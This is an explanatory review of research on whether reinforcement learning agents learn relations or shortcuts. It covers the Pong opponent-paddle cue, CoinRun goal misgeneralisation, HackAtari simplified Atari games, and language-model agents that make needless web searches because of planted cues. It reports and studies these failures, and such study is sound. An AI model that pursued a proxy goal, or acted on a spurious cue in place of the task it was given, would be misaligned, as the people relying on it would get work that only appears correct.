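# Whether reinforcement learning agents learn the relational structure of their environments, and how to test it

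## What it would mean for an agent to know objects and relations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and picks an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward, which in a game is usually the points just scored. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The values the network computes between observation and action are its activations. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

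That training procedure uses only the screen and the score, and never identifies objects. A person who watches the Atari game *Freeway* sees a chicken, a road and some cars, and notices when a car is just to the left of the chicken. An agent may get a high score without having learned that there are cars, or that a car matters because of its position relative to the chicken. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in the conclusion of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They hoped that HackAtari, their collection of altered Atari games, would help show whether agents have "truly internalized the relational structure of their environments" and act "for the right, generalizable reasons". Both phrases need more precise definitions before anyone can test whether they apply to an agent.

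### Objects, properties and relations

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) gives definitions that fit most of this literature. An entity, or object, is an element with attributes, such as a physical thing with a size and a mass. A relation is a property between entities. For example, a brick's colour is an attribute of the brick, and "heavier than" is a relation between the brick and a cup. Relations need not be spatial ("this key opens that lock"), and spatial relations need not depend on distance. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues point out in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that a ball can be left of a square whether they are a centimetre or a kilometre apart.

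There are two ways to write such facts down, and the choice affects what an agent can learn. The standard illustration is the blocks world, a simulated table with a few coloured blocks and a hand that can lift one block at a time. A propositional description is a fixed list of attribute values, with one slot for every fact that might hold: block 1 is green, block 1 is on block 2, block 1 is on block 3, and so on. A relational description uses predicates with open places, such as above(A,B), which is true when A is above B. A rule can then contain variables, as in "if A is above B, B is green and nothing is on A, pick up A". Whatever an agent learns with that rule about one pair of blocks applies to every other pair.

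In *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002) counted how many states a propositional description produces. Their agent had to pick up a green block after clearing away anything on top of it. The smaller of their two set-ups allowed 12 distinct arrangements of the blocks. But a propositional description gives every block an arbitrary name, and the different ways of assigning the names turned 12 arrangements into 5,760 states. Adding one block raised the figures to 60 arrangements and 172,800 states. The best policy in this format repeats the same rule for each name: if block 1 is green and clear, pick up block 1; otherwise, if block 2 is green and clear, pick up block 2; and so on. Their propositional agent never quite learned this policy, and they blame the repetition.

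They also tried a compromise, a deictic description, which names things by their role for the agent ("the block I am looking at") instead of by number. It did worse in the first experiments, though it ought to have generalised better. This was largely because an agent that sees only what it is looking at easily loses its place when it explores. So an agent may not find a general rule even when its description makes the rule easy to state.

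Relational reinforcement learning, which Finney and colleagues trace to Džeroski and co-workers, dates from around 2001. It combined reinforcement learning with inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that finds rules with variables in them, and represented states, actions and policies in a relational language. A person had to supply the predicates. Neural networks had traditionally been used with the propositional approach, and Zambaldi and colleagues sought to make them relational. Their network compares all pairs of entities, near or far, with one shared function. It learns which relations to compute through training, rather than being given predicates such as above(A,B). Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the field's recent successes as confined to propositional tasks that ignore the structure of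 the problem.

An object-centric agent receives a list of objects with their properties instead of raw pixels, but the list does not state how the objects are related. *Vejde* (2025), which presents a framework for learning on problems with explicit relations, therefore distinguishes such lists from relational descriptions. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game *Asterix*. A cauldron at (1,5) is five units to the right of a player at (1,0), and a cauldron at (3,9), on another platform, is five units to the right of a player at (3,4). The correct move is the same in both cases, but all the coordinates differ. According to the paper, an agent that reads absolute coordinates therefore has to learn the response afresh at each place.

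### Five squares, a berry and a lamp

A small invented world shows how several policies can earn the same score. An agent and a berry stand on two different squares of a line numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. That makes 20 arrangements, ten with the berry to the agent's right and ten with it to the left. The agent earns a reward for stepping towards the berry. A lamp is lit exactly when the berry is to the agent's right. Training covers 14 of the arrangements and leaves out the six in which the agent and berry occupy squares 1 and 3, 2 and 5, or 3 and 4, in either order. The agent and the berry each still occupy every square at some point in training, so only the pairings are new in the six left-out arrangements.

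An agent could follow any of three policies. The comparing policy compares the two positions and steps right if the berry's number is larger. The lamp policy steps right if the lamp is lit and left if it is dark. The memorising policy does not use the lamp but has a table of 14 entries, each giving a direction for one pair of squares. If a pair is not in the table, it picks a direction at random.

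| Policy | 14 training arrangements | The same 14, lamp reversed | 6 unseen arrangements, lamp normal | 6 unseen arrangements, lamp reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Lamp | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Memorising | 14 | 14 | 3 on average | 3 on average |

All three policies perform equally well in training. When the lamp is reversed, the lamp policy walks away from the berry every time, but the memorising policy still succeeds. On the six unseen arrangements, the lamp policy is always right, while the memorising policy has to guess and has a one in 64 chance of getting them all right. Someone who tested the lamp policy only on unseen arrangements would see perfect generalisation to new positions and might well conclude that the agent had learned "to the right of". Distinguishing the comparing policy from the other two therefore requires both changes, made together or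 one after the other.

The comparing policy is a relational policy because its choice depends on how the objects are related, so it also works with new objects and places where the same relation holds. The lamp policy relies on a shortcut. It uses the lamp, a spurious cue that coincides with the right action in training but is not what makes that action right. The memorising policy fails differently because it uses the correct facts (both positions) but stores them case by case.

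If the table held all 20 arrangements, no test of behaviour on five squares could distinguish it from the comparing policy. The difference would show only with a sixth square, which adds ten new arrangements. A score of 80 per cent on the five squares is also no evidence that an agent has learned any relation. A policy that ignores both the berry and the lamp, stepping right from squares 1 and 2 and left from the others, is correct in 16 of the 20 arrangements, because when the agent is near one end of the line, the berry is usually towards the other end.

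Real networks behave like the lamp policy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy task of telling stars from moons in which at least three rules work equally well: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or using location, which happened to correlate with the category. All three rules also succeed on test images drawn the same way as the training images, so such a test can't show which rule a network learned. A standard fully connected network trained on the task learned the location rule. The paper adds that which solution counts as the intended one depends on the observer, and the same is true of the lamp. If nobody ever reverses the lamp, following it is a good way to reach berries. Calling this policy a shortcut assumes that the agent should also succeed under other conditions.

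### Behaviour, information and use

Suppose a neural network implements each of these policies, and someone says that one of them "knows that the berry is to the right". This could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The behaviour claim is that the agent acts as if it knew the relation, both in the arrangements it trained on and in altered or unfamiliar ones. The evidence comes from zero-shot tests, which give the agent a changed or new task with no further training. A tester may use a task variation (a changed version of the training environment, kept for testing only), a new combination of objects, or a new input format. A drop in score is hard to interpret if the new task is also harder, so HackAtari consists mainly of simplifications, which are variations on which human players do as well as before or better. To compare different games, researchers use the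 human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0 and a human reference player at 1. They often summarise many such scores by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate.

According to some theorems that also start from behaviour, an agent that succeeds widely enough must have a world model, a representation that can be used to predict how actions affect the environment. Having a world model is a stronger condition than having a relation. The comparing policy doesn't need a world model, because it never has to work out that a step right from square 2 ends on square 3.

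The information claim is that the agent's activations carry the relation. Researchers test it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact out of a network's activations. They record the activations in many arrangements, label each record with whether the berry was to the right, fit the probe to some of the records and check it on the rest. A probe's success is informative only if the fact could have been missing from the part of the network being probed. In the berry world, the raw input already carries the relation. Suppose the input is ten on-off units, one for each square under the agent and one for each square under the berry. If the berry's units have weights 1 to 5 from left to right, and the agent's units have weights −1 to −5, the weighted sum is positive exactly when the berry is to the right. The simplest kind of probe can therefore read the relation perfectly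 from the input before the agent has learned anything. The output unit for "step right" also carries the relation in any agent that acts correctly, for whatever reason.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how several sciences speak of representation, and its distinctions apply to agents. On the most permissive view, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so every non-constant function of the input qualifies. Stricter views require the information to be relevant to the agent's goals and in a format that later stages can use. The retina's output, for example, contains the information about which object a person is looking at, but it needs much more processing before anything simple could read that information out. The strictest view requires that the system actually use the information.

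That last condition, the use claim, is that the agent's choices depend on what its activations carry. Testing it takes a causal intervention, in which researchers edit the activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. With the berry on the left, a researcher would rewrite the activations that encode its side to match "right", leave the rest alone, and watch which way the agent steps. If the lamp policy's network passed both positions from layer to layer without acting on them, a probe would find the relation, but editing it would not change the agent's behaviour, whereas editing the activations that encode the lamp would turn the agent round. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that a variable can be decodable from a network and play no part in its behaviour. It also warns that an edit that changes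 behaviour shows that a component matters but not which operation it performs, and that when researchers switch off one component, others downstream sometimes make up part of the loss.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that one reinforcement learning agent both holds information and uses it. The agent plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the paper reports that it forms internal plans that predict the long-term effects of its actions and influence which action it takes.

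Whether a state that nothing uses counts as a representation depends partly on one's purpose. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding (2023) that a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform a given task, and objects that tying the definition to a task makes it less general. For the HackAtari question, settling the definition matters less than distinguishing claims about information, use and behaviour. "Internalized" most naturally concerns information, "for the right reasons" concerns use, and a game score measures behaviour. Blüml and colleagues argue that only altering the environment can explicitly show an agent's reliance on shortcuts, because importance maps (pictures of which parts of the screen weigh most in a choice) show where the decisive input lies but not what the network does with it. They are right about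 the maps, since a bright patch on the berry would not reveal whether the agent compares its position with anything. But altering the environment is not the only way, because editing the network's trace of the lamp would also expose the lamp policy.

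## Separating a cue from what it predicts

Reversing the lamp in the berry world is an example of the simplest test for a shortcut. The tester picks a cue the agent may rely on, breaks the link between the cue and what it predicts, keeps everything else the same, and compares the agent's actions with and without the change.

A tester can break the link between a cue and what it predicts in two ways. One is to remove the cue, though a network may then fail merely because the screen looks unfamiliar. The other is to keep the cue but make it disagree with what it used to predict, as the reversed lamp does. This keeps the screen closer to normal but may change how hard the task is. A score on the altered task therefore needs to be compared with the score of an agent trained on that task, to show what is possible, and with the score of a policy designed to ignore the true object, to show how many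 successes come from luck.

### Pong: following the opponent instead of the ball

In the Atari game *Pong*, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth. A player scores a point when the other misses, and the game ends when one player reaches 21. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. To return the ball, the agent mainly needs to track one relation, which is whether the ball is above or below its paddle.

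According to Blüml and colleagues, Pong's program moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle follows the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6 per cent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, sampled every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames. In training, an agent can therefore do about as well by lining up its paddle with the opponent's as by lining it up with the ball. The opponent's paddle may even be the better guide, because the ball flickers on the Atari screen.

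Delfosse and colleagues discovered this shortcut because they were building agents whose decisions a person can read. Their system, SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), starts from a list of objects, as other object-centric agents do. A fixed set of functions computes relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns by reward to choose actions from these values, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the values. In one Pong position, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led the researchers to examine how the opponent moves, and they found the correlation.

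They tested the suspicion by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both SCoBots and standard networks that see only pixels, after training on ordinary Pong, dropped to about the level of random play. Importance maps had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball along with both paddles.

Hiding the paddle leaves open the objection about unfamiliar screens. A second variation, LazyEnemy, mostly avoids this objection because the opponent stays visible but stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) created the variation by overwriting the opponent's vertical position in the game's memory. An agent trained on ordinary Pong with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, scored an average of 16.0 on that game but −12.6 on LazyEnemy.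 Agents trained on LazyEnemy reached 18.1, so the variation is no harder to learn. A few human players averaged −13.7 on the original and −12.2 on the variation.

The agent and the people were thus about equally bad at LazyEnemy, so the final score alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. The change in score suggests one more strongly, because the agent's score dropped by 28.6 points while the people's did not drop. The agent still scored above random play (−20.1). It may take some account of the ball, or it may still benefit from the frozen paddle, which marks the height at which the ball set off.

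Once Delfosse and colleagues knew the cue, they could easily fix the problem. They deleted the opponent from the list of objects, along with other information they judged irrelevant, and trained new SCoBots. These averaged 17.5 on ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for the original ones, and could also beat an invisible opponent by playing vertical shots that the opponent struggles to catch. So a player does not need to see the opponent to play well. Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

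Both repairs need a person who already knows which object is misleading the agent. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, look for a more automatic repair. They point out that giving an agent a list of objects doesn't break the correlation between the ball and the opponent's paddle, because both are on the list. The two differ causally, since the agent must meet the ball wherever the opponent is. Their tool, COMET, therefore tries to recover the game's causal rules as a set of equations that form a world model.

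COMET records gameplay together with the contents of the game's memory. It searches for short formulas that link each visible property to a memory cell, such as "the ball's height is the value in this cell minus 14". It then searches for formulas that give each cell's next value, such as adding the value in another cell, which turns out to hold the ball's vertical speed. It repeats this search for each new cell that appears in a formula, until none are left. A language model then labels the variables with their likely meanings.

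From about 8,000 steps of human play, COMET found the correct memory cells for the positions of the ball and paddles and for the ball's speed, but it tied the opponent's speed to the ball's speed. The true rule compares two heights. COMET made this error because of the same correlation that misled the agents, since its search favours simple formulas and the false rule is simpler and fits nearly every recorded step. Dillies and colleagues propose to catch such errors by intervening, for instance by changing the ball's speed and checking whether the opponent's movement changes directly. They made some interventions by hand but had not yet built them into COMET. They also did not train an agent on the extracted model, so it is unknown whether the model would prevent the shortcut. COMET also needs access to a simulator's memory, and nothing comparable exists for an agent that learns in the physical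 world.

### CoinRun: capable play towards the wrong place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the best-known case of this kind, a simple platform game called CoinRun, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so there is a practically unlimited supply. But the coin is always at the end, so no number of these levels can show whether an agent has learned to get the coin or to get to the end.

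Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the coin from the end of the level. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Because an agent may hit the coin by accident on its way there, the researchers also measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin.

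Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show why such a baseline matters. Their own agent, trained in the same way, collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, but a policy that only runs and jumps to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's 3.63-point advantage could come entirely from being better at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in view behind it.

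The Pong agent and the CoinRun agent fail in different ways. With the opponent hidden, the Pong agent misses the ball and looks incompetent, because it used the wrong cue to locate the right object. The CoinRun agent still avoids obstacles skilfully but ends up in the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what the reward was for. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference between the two failures as one between a shortcut reward function and a shortcut policy.

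The boundary is not sharp. Delfosse and colleagues themselves describe the Pong case as goal misalignment, and the agent could be described as competently pursuing the goal of staying level with the opponent. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion that compares whether an agent's path is better explained by its heading for some goal or by a fixed rule from what it sees to what it does. On made-up paths in a small grid, the criterion gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for games like Pong the choice of description remains partly a matter of judgement.

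An agent that ignores the coin might instead be running to the right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, which favours "move right". The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. So the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin during the same training.

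*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the coin's position to test whether the agent intended to get it. If an agent runs to the end of the level to get the coin, it should change its route when the coin is directly in front of it. The standard agent does not, so the paper concludes that the agent never intended to get the coin.

An agent that ignores an object may or may not represent it internally. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the internal state of a CoinRun agent does not represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it often heads for that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Yet *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found parts of this agent's network that track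 the cheese, and several goals that take effect in different situations.

Varying the coin's position during training largely fixes the fault. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent handled coins placed anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues, using a proprietary algorithm, raised the success rate to 71.70 per cent without any reward from the new levels. But their agent explored and trained on levels of the new kind, and a person chose between two candidate goals for it, so this was not a zero-shot result.

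Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent. Suppose that scores on each level range from 0 to 1, and that the true goal and the substitute call for different behaviour on a fraction α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training finds a policy that is only nearly optimal, say within ε of the best average score. If α is no larger than ε, training could produce the agent that pursues the substitute. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it happens depends on which policies the network learns most easily.

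### Tool calls in language-model agents

The same test works on agents that read text instead of watching a screen. Language models now often act as agents that can call tools, such as a web search or a Python interpreter, and developers use reinforcement learning to teach them when to call each one. Whether a tool suits a question is a relation between the two. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent learns this relation or reacts to an irrelevant cue in the question.

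To measure the effect of a cue, they take questions that do not need a certain tool and present each one with and without the cue. They then subtract the rate of calls to that tool without the cue from the rate with it. In their most striking result, an agent searched the web at a rate of 40.1 per cent on school-level maths questions with the cue and 0.9 per cent on the same questions without it. The difference was 39.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for an agent trained without the cue, so the habit came from training and not from the wording of the cue.

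The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from Python. In each run, the researchers attached one cue to every question of one kind. Three of the cues had some association with searching: a label that looked like a web index entry, a tag marking a reference, and an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The web-index label produced the rise of 39.2 points on a set of maths questions that the agent had not trained on, and a rise of 19.9 points on problems like those in training. The other two cues produced rises of 7.7 to 21.7 points.

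Someone who checked only the answers could easily have missed this. On the school-level questions, the agent with the 39.2-point rise answered 83.0 per cent correctly with the cue and 84.4 per cent without it. The difference is small because an agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. But the habit can also reduce accuracy. On the same questions, accuracy was 81.6 per cent with the cue about answer tags and 93.4 per cent without it.

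Cues that suggested programming had almost no such effect. The researchers attached these cues to the maths problems, then measured how often the agents made needless Python calls on factual questions. Two of the three cues changed this rate by less than a point on questions like those in training. The third raised it by 5.2 points, but the rate also rose by 4.1 points in an agent trained without that cue.

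Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent learns a shortcut to a tool only once it can use the tool well. During training, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45 to about 75 per cent, while accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45 and 50. To check whether the programming cues were just weaker, they swapped the cues. Programming cues on the factual questions, where the agent did learn to search, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Search cues on the maths problems produced no meaningful rise in Python calls. They conclude that competence makes the shortcut possible and that a cue whose meaning fits the tool makes it much stronger. The swap supports the claim about meaning well, but the claim about competence is less secure because search was the only tool the agent mastered. Training an agent until it also mastered Python would be a better test.

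They also varied how reliably the cue went with search, using only the instruction about answer tags:

| Share of cue-bearing training questions that went with search | Rise in searches, maths like that in training (points) | Rise in searches, school-level maths (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

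More than half of the effect remains at an exception rate of 20 per cent, but it nearly disappears at 30 per cent. This threshold is unlikely to apply generally, because in CoinRun an exception rate of 2 per cent already helped greatly.

A penalty for unnecessary tool calls removed the needless searches. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each one that was not, compared with the one point it earned for a correct answer. The difference between questions with and without the cue fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy did not drop. However, the agent now almost never searched on maths problems, with or without the cue. It may have learned that maths problems never need a search, in which case the cue could still mislead it on some other kind of question.

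This small synthetic study used one model with 7 billion parameters, 30 training steps and one training run per condition, and the researchers planted all the cues. The basic effect appeared with three cues and on two sets of maths questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The finer findings are less certain, because one run cannot show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Yang and colleagues call for tests at larger scale and in more natural training.

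### Cues that nobody has named

Separating a cue from what it predicts can reveal an agent's reliance only on cues that someone thought to test, so an agent that passes may still be relying on something else. Pong is one of the simplest Atari games, and researchers have used it for years, but its shortcut went unnoticed until someone could see it in a readable decision tree.

A tester can also suspect roughly the right cue but describe it wrongly. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently because it preferred colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added a choice between a green line and a red line, and found that preferences in the two tests were clearly correlated. It attributes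 the apparent preference for colour over shape to whichever colour channel an agent happens to use to detect its goal. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, so an agent that detects green would choose the yellow gem over the red line without having learned anything about yellow itself.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the search for misleading cues, so that people have less need to guess them in advance. A second program chooses training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, a shortfall known as regret. If the agent always runs to the corner, its regret is highest on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the program chooses those levels even if nobody has identified the corner as a cue. The researchers prove that an agent which comes close enough to minimising its worst-case regret will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the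 available levels. The practical versions they tested did better than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. The guarantee also covers only levels that the program can build. For example, a program that can move the cheese but not recolour it cannot reveal that an agent runs to anything yellow.

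## Simplified games, with human players as the comparison

The tests in *Pong* and CoinRun each began with a cue that somebody already suspected the agent was relying on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) propose a test that can be run without a suspected cue. The tester simplifies a game in a way that makes it no harder for people, then checks whether a trained agent's score falls. They ran this test on many Atari games and had people play the altered versions too.

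### Why easier games make a better test

An agent may score lower on an altered game only because the game has become harder. If a tester doubles the speed of the cars in *Freeway*, even an agent that has learned exactly how its position relates to the cars' positions will get hit more often, and so will a person. If the tester stops the cars instead, the player only has to walk the chicken across a road where nothing moves, so difficulty can't explain a low score.

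The argument requires that the agent already plays the original game well and that the altered game demands no new skill. If both conditions hold and the agent's score still collapses, the agent was relying on something that the change removed and that playing well does not require. Human players are used to check the second condition. The agent does not have to match their scores, only to keep roughly its original score.

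Researchers had altered Atari games before, though mostly without this check. Farebrother and colleagues (2018) used the difficulty and mode switches built into the original cartridges. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a tester can set up any situation directly. They distinguished situations that an agent's own policy leads to, situations that some other way of playing would lead to, and situations that no play could produce. In the game *Amidar*, their networks made poor decisions in situations only slightly different from those they normally reached, even though nobody had chosen the situations to make the networks fail. This result matters below because an easier game is also unfamiliar to the agent.

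### Changing a game through its memory

HackAtari changes a game by overwriting its memory, as in the LazyEnemy version of *Pong*. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and the emulator researchers use to run the games lets a program read and overwrite any of them. In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues started from an existing map of the memory cells that hold each object's properties. In *Freeway*, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, so writing 0 into them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into each makes all the cars drive at one speed, in a column.

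Some changes require working out which memory cell controls an object. *Pong* stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 does nothing because the game rewrites that cell at the next step. A variation can overwrite memory at every step, for example to keep an enemy from appearing, or only when a new game starts, for example to swap the layout of a maze.

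Three variations show the range. In one version of *Freeway*, the cars are visible but stationary, so any player can cross safely. In *Frostbite*, the player jumps between rows of ice blocks that drift sideways, and each landing on a white block adds a piece to an igloo. The variation keeps the ice still, so the player no longer has to time the jumps. In *Space Invaders*, the player shoots at rows of aliens from behind shields, and the variation shifts the shields by one or three pixels. A person would hardly notice this change on a screen of 160 by 210 pixels.

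### Eight altered games in the first study

The 2024 paper tried the idea on a small scale. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 10 million frames, three times per game, and tested them on altered versions without further training. They also trained new PPO agents on each altered version, to check that it could be learned at all. At least three people per game practised on the original and then played both versions. These are the average scores, leaving out *Pong*:

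| Variation | PPO, original game | Same agents, variation | PPO trained on the variation | People, original | People, variation | Random play, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| *Donkey Kong*, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 | 0 |
| *Freeway*, cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 0 |
| *Freeway*, cars in one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
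| *Frostbite*, static ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 | 59.4 |
| *Kangaroo*, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 | 135 |
| *Space Invaders*, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 | 109 |

The agents' scores fall in every row, but one-armed *Boxing* is weaker evidence than the others. People also got worse at it, so it is not a simplification, and the agents' 89-point drop may have happened because the game became harder.

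*Kangaroo* looks like the most dramatic case. Monkeys and falling coconuts normally threaten the player, who climbs to rescue a baby kangaroo. With both dangers removed, people scored five times as much and the agents scored nothing. But agents trained on this simplified version also scored nothing. Delfosse and colleagues explain that PPO never learned to reach the end of the level because it never received a reward for doing so, and they note elsewhere that the game can award more points for punching monkeys than for the rescue. Removing the monkeys therefore removes a source of points, and even an agent that knew exactly where monkeys are and when a punch lands would do no better. The zero shows that the agent had not learned the task the game's designers intended, as with CoinRun's coin, but not that it had learned no relations. The same caution applies to *Donkey Kong* without barrels,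 which has the same pattern of zeros.

That leaves five rows in which people did at least as well and PPO could learn the altered game. With random play counted as zero, the transferred agents in those rows scored 15 per cent of what agents trained on the variation scored in *Ms. Pac-Man*, 22 per cent in *Frostbite*, 36 per cent in *Space Invaders*, and 70 and 75 per cent in the two versions of *Freeway*. Delfosse and colleagues conclude from *Ms. Pac-Man* that the agents follow a remembered pattern instead of navigating. The scores fit that conclusion well, and if it is right, these agents resemble the memorising policy of the berry world.

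*Frostbite* is less clear, because the agents had not mastered the original game and so the first premise fails. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) explains that finishing the first igloo takes 15 blocks, and entering it then earns 160 points per block, or 2,400 points. Agents that average 313 points can only rarely have finished an igloo. Since they had little skill in the original game, the static-ice version could show little about whether that skill was superficial.

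The human figures are also uncertain. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the standard deviation among players was 3,725 points on the original and 5,097 on the variation, so the average rise of 1,557 could easily be due to chance. A follow-up study would need longer training and more people.

### The larger study

The 2025 study had both. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues trained agents with several standard pixel-based algorithms for 200 million frames, twenty times as many as before, and repeated the training with different random seeds. They then froze each agent and ran it for 30 episodes per game. The main text gives 30 variations and 134 human participants, but the appendices list 32 variations on 17 games and 160 participants, of whom 128 remained in the analysis. The paper does not explain the figure of 134, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the findings.

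The study reports human-normalised scores and interquartile means, and also a measure called performance change. For an agent that scores S on a game where random play scores R, it is

performance change = [(S on variation − R on variation) − (S on original − R on original)] / |S on original − R on original|

If an agent scores 100 on the original and 60 on the variation, and random play scores 20 on both, the change is (40 − 80)/80, or −50 per cent. A value of 0 means the agent lost nothing, and −100 per cent means it plays no better than chance. Subtracting the random score prevents points that random play would also earn from masking a loss. But the measure does not adjust for how many points the altered game makes available. In the 2024 table, the *Frostbite* agents lost only 15 per cent of their raw score, while agents trained on the static ice scored more than three times as much as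 on the original game.

IMPALA, an algorithm that trains one network on play gathered from many copies of a game at once, lost more than 50 per cent of its performance on the altered versions of 10 of the 15 games in the human study. People also did worse on the altered versions of two of the 15, so by the study's own standard those two are not simplifications. Even if both are among IMPALA's ten large losses, it still lost more than 50 per cent on eight of the other 13 games. Some of the failures are on very simple tasks. In their summary of the work, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues mention agents that fail to cross a road on which no car is driving.

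The study is a preprint presented at two workshops in 2025, but its central observation looks solid. Large drops in performance appear across many games and more than one algorithm, and the 2024 paper found them in a separate set of agents. The title and the explanation that agents rely on shortcuts both go beyond this observation and need separate scrutiny.

### Practice, unfamiliar screens and wrong relations

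People and agents faced different tests. Each person had 15 minutes with the altered game and could learn during that time, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The page introducing each game to the human players also described what had changed. For example, a person who has read that the cars are stopped can decide to walk straight across before seeing the road.

If people score as well on a variation as on the original, the variation may be no harder, or it may be somewhat harder and the players may have made up the difference with practice. A comparison group that spent the same 15 minutes on the unchanged game would distinguish these explanations. This is hardly a concern for stopped cars, which clearly make the task easier, but it matters more for a rearranged maze.

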